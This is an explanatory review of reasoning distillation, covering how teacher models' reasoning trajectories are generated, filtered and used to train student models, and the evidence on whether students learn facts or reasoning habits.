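# Synthetic reasoning trajectories from teacher models: benefits, noise and the transfer of world knowledge

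## Teachers, students and reasoning trajectories

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on worked solutions produced by another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. Researchers call these solutions rationales, reasoning traces or chains of thought, among other names. The term "reasoning trajectory" covers them all and means the written steps between a question and its final answer. Developers like the method because it is fairly cheap and students often score much higher afterwards, though it is harder to tell what the students have learned.

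### Language models and written steps

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) builds everything else from this operation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the context and repeats.

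A model turns a context into probabilities using its parameters, or weights, which usually number in the billions. Training changes these weights, and whatever the model learns about chemistry, arithmetic or the layout of a good proof consists of those changes.

A trajectory is simply more text of this kind. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model that finds 15% of 80 by first producing the working (10% is 8, 5% is half of that, 8 + 4 = 12) and then the answer. Many models put marker tokens around the working so that software can hide it from the user. The working helps because every token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one. When the model has to produce "12", the context already contains "8 + 4".

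### A worked example

What mass of carbon dioxide does 10 g of calcium carbonate release when it decomposes fully? A teacher's trajectory for this school chemistry question might read as follows.

| Text of the trajectory | Ingredient |
|---|---|
| Heated calcium carbonate splits into calcium oxide and carbon dioxide: CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂. | Fact |
| The molar masses are 100 g/mol for CaCO₃ and 44 g/mol for CO₂. | Fact |
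| 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 mol of CaCO₃, which gives 0.1 mol of CO₂. | Operation |
| 0.1 × 44 = 4.4 g. | Operation |
| Let me check that. | Control move |
| 44 is 44% of 100, and 4.4 is 44% of 10. | Operation |
| The answer is 4.4 g. | Answer |

The facts are world knowledge, because the question does not supply them and someone who has never seen the reaction cannot work it out by careful thought. The operations follow from the facts by arithmetic. The control move contains no chemistry, and the same words would fit a problem in geometry or contract law. Researchers usually use "reasoning patterns" to mean moves of this sort, together with habits such as splitting a problem into parts or going back after a dead end.

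The ingredients overlap. A student that has stored the atomic masses of carbon and oxygen can calculate the 44 (12 + 16 + 16), so for that student the line is partly a fact and partly an operation. Converting grams to moles first is a procedure that could arguably take either label.

Researchers also draw the line between facts and reasoning in different places. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory into factual knowledge and reasoning behaviours. It counts the exact execution of calculations as factual knowledge, so "0.1 × 44 = 4.4" falls in the same category as the molar masses. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) defines a fact more narrowly, as an arbitrary association that nobody could derive from other facts, and defines skill as the ability to look facts up in the right order and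 carry the results forward. Two papers can therefore both conclude that students learn reasoning and not facts while using different definitions of each.

### The training loss

The usual way to train the student is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training starts from a base model, the student as it stood before, and adjusts the weights so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. For one question and one trajectory the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

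$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y is the target text of T tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the target tokens before it. θ is the student's weights, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token at that position. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the loss positive or zero. The loss shrinks as the student gives the teacher's tokens higher probability. In practice, the training software averages the loss over many questions.

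The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss in this form, with the target y = [r; a], the rationale r followed by the answer a. The question's tokens are part of the context but add nothing to the sum. The context y_{<t} is always the teacher's text, so during this training the student never has to continue from its own mistakes.

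In the calcium carbonate trajectory, suppose that the base model gives probability 0.05 to "44" as the molar mass of carbon dioxide, 0.90 to "4.4" as the product of 0.1 and 44, and 0.02 to "Let" as the start of the next sentence after the calculation. If each is a single token, they contribute 3.0, 0.1 and 3.9 to the loss, for a total of 7.0. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.90, the total falls to 0.3. The first token states a fact, the second gives the result of an operation and the third begins a control move, but the loss adds up their contributions without distinguishing between these types.

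The strength of the training signal depends on how improbable the token was. For a token with probability p, the gradient on its raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. In the example, that is 0.95 for the fact, 0.10 for the operation and 0.98 for the control move. This student gets a strong push towards the molar mass, a similarly strong one towards checking, and hardly any towards arithmetic it could already do. A student that already gave "44" a probability of 0.95 would get almost nothing from the same line. What a student learns from a trajectory therefore depends on what it lacked as well as on the text.

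*HEAL* (2026), a paper on reasoning distillation, splits the sum into one part for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens. The first part still mixes facts with reasoning steps.

### Two other training signals

SFT on a teacher's text uses only the tokens the teacher produced. An older kind of distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2015 as knowledge distillation, according to *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025). The teacher's probabilities are called soft labels when they serve as training targets. After "the molar mass of carbon dioxide is", the teacher might give 0.90 to "44" and 0.08 to "44.01", and the student trains to match the whole distribution, which holds more information per position than a single token does. The developer needs access to those probabilities, and many commercial models do not expose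 them in full. In on-policy distillation, the variant that Tang and Yang study, the student generates the text and the teacher's probabilities serve as the target at each position, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no teacher, because the model trains on its own attempts. It makes several attempts at a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that passed more probable. In the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a model discussed below, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of 16 attempts at the calcium carbonate question end in the correct answer, 4.4 g, those 4 get a weight of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the model never produces the right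 reaction, RLVR cannot reinforce it. Imported facts are a much more pressing problem for distillation because a teacher's trajectory can contain a reaction that the student would never produce itself.

### From self-taught rationales to DeepSeek-R1

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the direct predecessor of today's practice, trained a model on its own rationales, without a separate teacher. It gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and had it generate rationales for thousands of questions. It kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on them and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, *STaR* showed it the correct answer and had it generate a rationale for that answer, an early example of what can be called an answer-conditioned trajectory.

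On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% after training on answers alone and 72.5% with STaR. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the corresponding figures were 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.7%. Both kinds of training used the correct answers, and apart from the few examples in the prompt, the facts in the rationales came from GPT-J's own weights. Imported facts are therefore unlikely to explain STaR's advantage over training on answers alone, although the filter may have strengthened true associations over false ones.

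Between late 2022 and the middle of 2023, several groups switched to much larger models for producing rationales. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solve questions step by step, discarded solutions with wrong answers and trained small models on the rest. On MultiArith, a test of multi-step arithmetic, a student with 6.7 billion parameters rose from 5% to 33%, and to 53% when the training data included up to 64 different solutions per question. On CommonsenseQA, however, the same student scored 57% when trained on trajectories, below the 76% it reached when trained on answers alone.

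These early papers differ on what a student gains from a trajectory. Ho and colleagues hold that the structure of the teacher's text matters more than its specific content. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, count the content as a benefit: a rationale can teach the student task knowledge such as "Area = length × width", which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn. Their students learned to produce labels and rationales as two separate tasks, so at test time they could give the label without any written working. On one benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained this way on 12.5% of the data beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. Since the student did not need to write out any working at test time, the rationales must have helped by changing its weights during training.

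Trajectories were a few sentences long until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first applied RLVR directly to a base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping to a format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the trajectories grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. They came to include alternative approaches and checks, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent during training, although nobody had written these habits into the training examples.

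DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning trajectories, to train students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These students received only SFT (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), and DeepSeek reported that they did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Long trajectories from a strong teacher have been standard training material ever since, and they give the teacher far more room to state facts.

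### Which ingredient raised the score?

The standard measure of success is accuracy, also written pass@1: the chance that a single attempt at a question is correct, averaged over the test. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, researchers estimate it from repeated attempts. Yu and colleagues, for instance, draw 16 responses to each mathematics problem and average the results. (Coverage, or pass@k, is a different measure, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.)

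Suppose three students all fail the calcium carbonate question. The first has the wrong molar mass for carbon dioxide. The second has the right facts but makes a mistake in the division. The third makes the same mistake only occasionally, and would catch it if it checked its work. After training on a teacher's chemistry trajectories, all three answer 4.4 g. Their accuracy improves equally, but only the third has learned a habit, checking its work, that would also help in geometry. A higher chemistry score therefore doesn't show what a student has learned. Tang and Yang make the same point about benchmarks in general, where a higher score can come from new facts, better skill in combining facts, or both, and a test of final answers alone cannot separate them. When trajectories meant to teach reasoning also supply new facts, the score mixes the two effects, a problem one may call knowledge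 contamination.

Simple tools can sometimes partly separate arithmetic errors from errors in setting up a solution. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) trained T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on trajectories from Google's PaLM, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.11% to 21.99%. They then ran a calculator over the student's output, recomputing every equation and carrying the corrected values forward, which raised accuracy to 38.21%. Many of the remaining failures had therefore been arithmetic errors in solutions that were otherwise set up correctly.

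The role of factual knowledge was harder to isolate. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on scattered general knowledge, Magister and colleagues report a smaller gain, from 68.12% to 71.98%, and suggest that the student lacked the facts it needed. They did not test this by supplying the facts. In their table, however, the 71.98% is for a student trained on the reasoning steps included with the dataset. The student trained on PaLM's trajectories scored 67.15%, slightly below the baseline.

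## How trajectories are generated, filtered and used for training

DeepSeek built its 800,000 samples with a pipeline that most later projects have followed in outline. A developer collects questions, has the teacher attempt each one several times and discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer. The developer then removes duplicates and anything that overlaps with the test sets, often selects the harder or more varied examples, and fine-tunes a model on what remains. Almost all the checks cover the final answer or surface features of the text, such as its length, so the facts and reasoning steps in the middle of a trajectory mostly go unchecked.

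### Collecting questions

Questions suit this purpose best when a program can check their answers, which is why mathematics and programming dominate. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this breakdown of the samples:

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

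That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code account for 92% of them and science for about 1%. Most of the general samples have little to do with reasoning. They include writing, translation and factual question answering, and DeepSeek reused many of them from the training data of its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The R1 students therefore received some facts directly, as answers to factual questions, in addition to any in the trajectories.

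The choice of questions can greatly affect the student's performance. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on pipelines of this kind, changing one step at a time. Each experiment fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. With DeepSeek-R1 writing all the answers, the best source of programming questions produced a student that averaged 38.8%, compared with 21.6% for the worst. Questions written by language models did about as well as questions written by people. Mixing many sources lowered the average, from 41.3% with the two best code sources to 36.4% with sixteen.

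Some datasets contain no human-written questions. For *CHIMERA* (2026), Zhu, Feng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 list 1,179 topics across eight subjects and then write PhD-level problems on them, each with a short answer. This is cheap and covers far more subjects than competition archives do, but no person has confirmed the answers, so checking them matters more.

### Sampling several attempts and rejecting the wrong ones

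Developers draw several trajectories per question and keep those that reach the right answer, a method called rejection sampling. If the teacher solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one correct trajectory in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the teacher makes 16 attempts at each question, it produces at least one usable trajectory for 97% of the questions it solves 20% of the time, but for only 15% of those it solves 1% of the time. The hardest questions therefore tend to drop out of the training data unless the developer samples many more attempts.

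DeepSeek sampled its reasoning trajectories from an intermediate version of R1, saved after a first stage of reinforcement learning. A program checked the answers that rules could verify. For other questions, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the output matched a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped trajectories that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read.

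DeepSeek reports that creating its fine-tuning data took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is little more than a cent per sample. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 GPU-hours. The $10,000 excludes salaries and the cost of creating the teacher model.

An answer check misses errors that don't change the final answer. Suppose a trajectory for the calcium carbonate question wrongly adds that the compound decomposes at 100 °C. It still ends in 4.4 g and passes, so the student trains on the false temperature. Multiple-choice questions add to the problem because guesses can also pass. A teacher guessing at random among four options would produce at least one passing trajectory in 16 attempts 99% of the time. This is a concern in practice, since *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) resamples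 the questions that a teacher gets wrong, up to a fixed limit, and about 97% of its question pool is multiple-choice.

*CHIMERA* also checks the questions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini each check whether a problem is well posed and its recorded answer is right, and a problem is kept only if it passes both checks. GPT-5 is checking its own work, though, and two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. The next step offers some protection, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B solves each problem from scratch and only trajectories that reach the recorded answer are used for supervised fine-tuning. Problems without a correct trajectory can still be used for reinforcement learning, which needs only the answer.

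Rejection sampling is standard practice, but Guha and colleagues found no significant gain from any answer filter they tried.

### Duplicates and test questions

To keep test material out of training, DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pre-training data. DeepSeek applied the same filter to the mathematics questions for fine-tuning, which it took only from competitions held before 2023.

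This kind of string matching needs no language model and runs quickly over very large datasets, but it misses paraphrases, as DeepSeek acknowledges. For example, "Ten grams of CaCO₃ break down completely; how much CO₂ escapes?" shares no ten-word run with the calcium carbonate question, although the two are essentially the same problem. The filter also cannot correct for test answers that the teacher memorised during its own training.

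Duplicate questions mattered less. Guha and colleagues combined three levels of deduplication (none, exact matches only, near matches too) with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. The nine student models trained on the resulting science data all averaged between 34.2% and 36.2%. The final OpenThoughts dataset uses 16 answers per question, so its 1.2 million examples cover at most about 75,000 different questions.

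Each dataset in this experiment was the same size, so the one with 16 answers per question covered only about 2,000 questions, while the one with a single answer per question covered more than 31,000. With exact duplicates removed, the student trained on 2,000 science questions scored 49.7% on the science benchmarks, and the student trained on 31,000 scored 47.5%. This suggests that breadth of factual coverage was not driving the scores, but it does not establish it, because 16 trajectories for one question can mention different facts, and repetition may help the student learn a fact.

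### Selecting the harder and more varied examples

A developer with more questions than its budget allows it to answer must choose among them. Guha and colleagues had a small model rate the difficulty of programming questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a model gave the longest responses. The best method raised average scores in mathematics and code by about 4 to 6 points compared with random selection. Each method requires one short model call per question, which takes much less computation than generating a full trajectory.

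Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, worked with a broader pool, 2.8 million questions across thirteen fields that include law, medicine and history as well as science. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher. They tried several ways of choosing among its trajectories:

- To favour long trajectories, they kept one of l tokens with probability (l/5,000)^2.5, so that a trajectory of 2,500 tokens had an 18% chance of staying.
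- To favour variety, they had a model label the strategies in each trajectory, such as checking a result or backtracking, and sampled fewer of those with very few strategies or very many.
- As a proxy for difficulty, they looked for questions on which R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, a model without long reasoning, gave different answers.

Students learned more per example from difficult examples with varied strategies than from random ones. However, Llama may disagree with R1 either because it made a mistake in a long argument or because it lacked a fact that R1 had. The third method, which selects for disagreement, could therefore fill a dataset with trajectories that contain facts a weaker model lacks, and the label "difficult" would not distinguish these from trajectories that are hard to reason through.

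### How many examples?

Two well-known datasets from early 2025, LIMO and s1, contain about 1,000 hand-picked examples each, and their success in mathematics led to a "less is more" hypothesis. Li and colleagues dispute it. They trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 examples, and their students' scores on broad science and general-knowledge benchmarks kept rising, even when the examples were chosen at random. Both findings could be right. A thousand examples can demonstrate a habit such as checking one's work, but they contain relatively few facts. If small sets mainly bring out habits and larger ones also supply facts, small sets should do well in mathematics and larger ones should help on tests that cover many subjects. But more practice at reasoning in unfamiliar subjects would produce the same pattern.

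OpenThoughts also gained from more training data. After training on 1.2 million examples, its 7-billion-parameter student scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Guha and colleagues also report a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. That lead may be overstated, because they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on the benchmark, while DeepSeek reports 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure, the lead is under 5 points.

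*CHIMERA*, with only 9,225 problems, appears to strongly support the use of small datasets. Zhu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that already produced long trajectories. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 86.9% on AIME 2024 and from 65.8% to 70.1% on GPQA Diamond, but did not improve on AIME 2025. Training the original model instead on OpenThoughts-114K, an earlier OpenThoughts release with twelve times as many problems, lowered accuracy to 60.5% on AIME 2024 and 41.9% on GPQA Diamond.

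Those datasets also differ in solution length and teacher. CHIMERA's solutions average about 11,000 words and those of OpenThoughts-114K about 3,900, so CHIMERA has nearly a quarter as much text. CHIMERA's teacher is newer. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the OpenThoughts-114K trajectories, scores 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly below the student's score before training on either dataset. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the older data does not match the model's ability. The CHIMERA student was also trained with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so its gains cannot all be attributed to the trajectories.

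### Fine-tuning, and DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning

The last step, fine-tuning the student, is the simplest. DeepSeek trained each student for two or three passes over its 800,000 samples, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example. Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. For the CHIMERA student, it took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, and the reinforcement learning that followed took about seven days on the same machines.

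DeepSeek's smallest student, released in January 2025 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 49.9% and the student scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These results are consistent with a small model that has learned long mathematical reasoning but has little room for scientific facts, though they could also reflect the student's training, which was mostly in mathematics.

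DeepSeek also tested whether a small model needs a teacher. It trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B directly with large-scale reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 samples.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

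*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the course of several research projects, quotes DeepSeek's conclusion that reinforcement learning on a small model "may not even achieve the performance of distillation".

The comparison did a lot to make distillation the default for small models, but it is now dated. The 4-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues started from already beats both of these 32-billion-parameter students on AIME 2024. The comparison is also less even than it looks in the table, because the distilled student benefited from a reinforcement learning run on a 671-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek paid for separately. The teacher's text also supplied both facts and checking habits, and the 25.6-point gap on AIME could come from any mixture of the two.

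### One teacher with reasoning on or off

A student trained on a strong teacher's trajectories may do well simply because the teacher is strong. To separate the effect of the trajectories from that of the teacher, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, had one teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer the same 1.6 million questions with and without a long trajectory. They then trained the same base models, in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on each set of answers separately and tested them on twelve benchmarks.

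Training on trajectories helped most on mathematics and on open-ended tasks, where the student has to write out an answer. On these tasks, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on trajectories matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary answers. The benefit was smaller and less consistent on general multiple-choice questions, and training on ordinary answers remained competitive for students below 1.5 billion parameters.

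Model size mattered more when all the training questions were mathematical. In that case, training on trajectories gave better results on mathematics benchmarks than training on ordinary answers for models with about 1.5 billion parameters or more. On general multiple-choice tests, trajectories helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and on general open-ended tasks they helped only at 14 billion.

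Trajectories helped least on the general multiple-choice benchmarks, which depend more on stored knowledge and everyday common sense than the general open-ended ones do. Two of the three open-ended benchmarks, SQuAD and CoQA, provide a passage with each question, so the student needs few facts of its own. This fits the view that trajectories mainly teach students how to work through a problem. The experimental design does not prove it, because a long trajectory also states more facts than a short answer to the same question. A teacher also tends to be right more often with reasoning switched on, so the students trained on trajectories may also have seen more correct answers.

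This benefit takes extra training compute. Boizard and colleagues compared students' accuracy with the compute used to train them, and students trained only on trajectories were never the most accurate for a given amount of compute. It was better to train a larger student on ordinary answers, or to make trajectories a quarter to three quarters of the data.

### Shortened trajectories

Long trajectories take a lot of compute to train on and teach the student to write at length, so it would help if much of their text were padding that could be removed. The survey by Yu and colleagues reports a common view that longer trajectories teach more, but it also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises with length and then falls.

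Griot and colleagues generated about 283,000 trajectories with correct answers from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then shortened every trajectory, with instructions to preserve the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. The shortened versions averaged between 9% and 21% of the original length. They trained four student models on the originals or on one of the shortened sets.

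The savings were large. Shortened trajectories cut the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original and made training 2 to 7.6 times faster. The students' own outputs became 3 to 19 times shorter, which saves money every time someone uses the model. But the original trajectories gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by 2.2 to 8.5 points. These are the results with Llama-3.3-70B as the rewriter and all of the student's weights open to training:

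| Student | Qwen teacher: original → shortened | gpt-oss teacher: original → shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% → 48.1% | 57.7% → 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% → 66.5% | 75.4% → 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% → 83.4% | 86.6% → 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% → 76.9% | 84.4% → 77.6% |

A control experiment shows that how trajectories are shortened matters. Griot and colleagues cut off the Qwen teacher's original trajectories at the length of the Ministral versions, so that both sets had the same number of tokens. Training on the cut-off text gave substantially worse results than training on the rewritten text for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, and for the smallest student when only a small set of added weights was trained. The larger students performed about equally well with either.

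Removing the trajectory entirely hurt performance more. The best student trained only on answers scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% when the same student was trained with the original trajectories. Some of the other answer-only students kept generating text until they hit the length limit, so their very low scores are weak evidence about the value of reasoning.

A rewriter with those instructions should keep most of the facts that the answer depends on, so the shortened trajectories would mainly lose repeated checks and abandoned approaches. The lower accuracy could mean that students had been learning something from those checks and false starts. It could equally mean that the students had learned to write less, and so had less working in front of them at test time. Griot and colleagues' experiment does not separate these explanations.

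### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI published a related comparison in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, after SFT and a small amount of reinforcement learning, students trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better with a model's exact reasoning traces than with high-level summaries of them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private, but the result agrees with Griot and colleagues' findings on open models. A summary leaves out facts as well as steps, so the cause of the difference is unclear here too.

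The finding is one reason developers now hide the full reasoning of their commercial models. Hiding it limits which models can serve as teachers. For *CHIMERA*, Zhu and colleagues could use GPT-5 to write the problems but needed an open model to write the solutions, because GPT-5 does not show users its full trajectories.

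## Why human-written reasoning is costly, uneven and hard to learn from

If companies hide their models' reasoning, developers could pay people to write trajectories instead. This is slow and expensive. People also make mistakes, write in different styles, and can only explain problems they can solve. Even when human solutions are careful and correct, a student model often learns less from them than from a model's text. In some experiments, it learns less from them than from solutions that end in a wrong answer.

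### Price and time

Writing solutions by hand takes a lot of work, even for grade-school word problems. To build GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems and solutions, then used a data-labelling company to produce the rest. Other workers re-solved every problem, and the team repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. The paper does not report the cost.

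GSM1k, a later set in the same style, has 1,205 problems, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, reports that a team of annotators spent three weeks on it, including a review, a second solve and an independent audit.

These solutions are also very short. Zhu and colleagues put the average at 52 words for GSM8K and 90 for MATH, a set of competition problems. The OpenThoughts-114K trajectories are about 76 times as long as GSM8K's solutions. As a rough illustration, if a skilled person earning $30 an hour needed two hours to write one long solution, a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, with 800,000 samples, would cost $48 million. DeepSeek reports a cost of about $10,000. Harder problems take far longer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimate that problems in the FrontierMath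 benchmark typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve.

### Errors in questions and answers

Estimates of GSM8K's error rate range from under 2% to 9%. After the repairs, Cobbe and colleagues' contractors still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems in a smaller sample. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the recorded answers to 1,000 test problems with those of OpenAI's o3 and found that 9 questions were ambiguous and 11 recorded answers were wrong, for a combined error rate of 2%.

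The highest figure comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave 300 of the test questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They judged 26 questions badly written and found one wrong answer, or 9% in total, although the paper's introduction puts the rate at 5%. One of the bad questions mentions ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". Using several models leads to more questions being inspected than using o3 alone, which probably explains part of why this figure is higher. The 9% is a lower bound for this sample, because a flawed question was not inspected if every model gave the recorded answer.

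Some other human-made sets are worse. Cobbe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of MathQA, another collection of word problems, contains inconsistencies. But Vendrow and colleagues found only 9 bad questions out of 600 in three sets of logic puzzles generated by a program.

All these checks of GSM8K cover the question and the final answer, not mistakes in the written steps. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that more of the problems may contain subtle errors.

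### Differences between annotators

Annotators disagree more as the material gets harder. For *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of flawed mathematics, several qualified annotators judged whether model-written questions and answers were correct. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.88 for simple questions and 0.72 for challenging ones. For answers, the corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.76.

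Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is also hard. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in each model-written solution. Even after the researchers dropped the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others, the measured rates of faulty reasoning were noisy.

People also explain their reasoning in different ways. Cobbe and colleagues asked their writers to explain as much as possible but let them use their own styles. This variety makes a good test set, since the problems and solutions don't all follow one template. But in training data, it means the student sees the same calculation laid out in many ways.

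Better instructions and more checking can reduce these problems, but they can't remove the limit on what annotators can solve. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) points out that human annotation offers no clear path to problems beyond that limit. A model teacher has a limit too, but a developer can raise it by sampling more attempts or switching to a newer model.

### Solutions without the search

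People usually write up a solution after they have solved the problem, and the tidy result leaves out the ideas that failed, the special cases that suggested the right approach and the reasons for giving up on a method.

People can also write reasoning steps in a different order from a model. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) gives a geometry example. A model might find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows the result may state it first and justify it afterwards. A student model trained on that text has to predict the conclusion before any of the supporting steps are in its context, which trains it to guess.

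Training on human solutions can still help. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's human solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. This result doesn't show whether a model's solutions would have worked better or worse.

### Fifty problems solved by people and by a model

Du and colleagues made that comparison directly. They took 50 problems at about the level of American high-school mathematics competitions from an online forum. Volunteers who had been successful competitors, by then students, professors and engineers, wrote the human solutions. They revised them three times, producing four versions:

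1. Detailed accounts of their thinking, with instructions not to imitate models such as DeepSeek-R1.
2. The same solutions under headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach".
3. The second version with an added section that tried special cases or simpler forms of the problem.
4. A version with the steps rearranged into the order in which someone might discover them.

For the synthetic set, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, attempted each problem 512 times, and Du and colleagues kept one correct trajectory per problem. These trajectories averaged about 3,400 tokens and the human solutions 2,700 to 3,200, so the two sets did not differ much in length.

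The student was the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The test had 256 problems from two American competitions, AIME and HMMT, held in 2024 and 2025, and the student attempted each problem 64 times. Besides pass@1, Du and colleagues recorded how often the most common of the 64 answers was correct.

| Training material | Examples | pass@1 | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, 20 QwQ trajectories in the prompt | 0 | 5.4% | 13.3% |
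| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| QwQ trajectories | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| QwQ trajectories | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Training on twenty QwQ trajectories was enough for a model to beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model without long reasoning, which scored 11.7% on pass@1. None of the human-written versions did better than the first, and none clearly beat giving the untrained model examples in its prompt.

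Du and colleagues then tried to improve the human text by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, add moments of doubt and checking to version 4. When the prompt contained only instructions, the edited set raised pass@1 to 7.8%. When the prompt also included QwQ examples, pass@1 reached 10.0%, although the editing had cut the solutions to less than half their length. Both results were still below those of the 72-billion-parameter model.

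Editing the chat model's own solutions made little difference. Training on 4,953 unedited solutions gave a pass@1 of 11.5%, while training on solutions edited in three different ways gave between 11.1% and 12.4%. One of the three methods planted mistakes and then corrected them.

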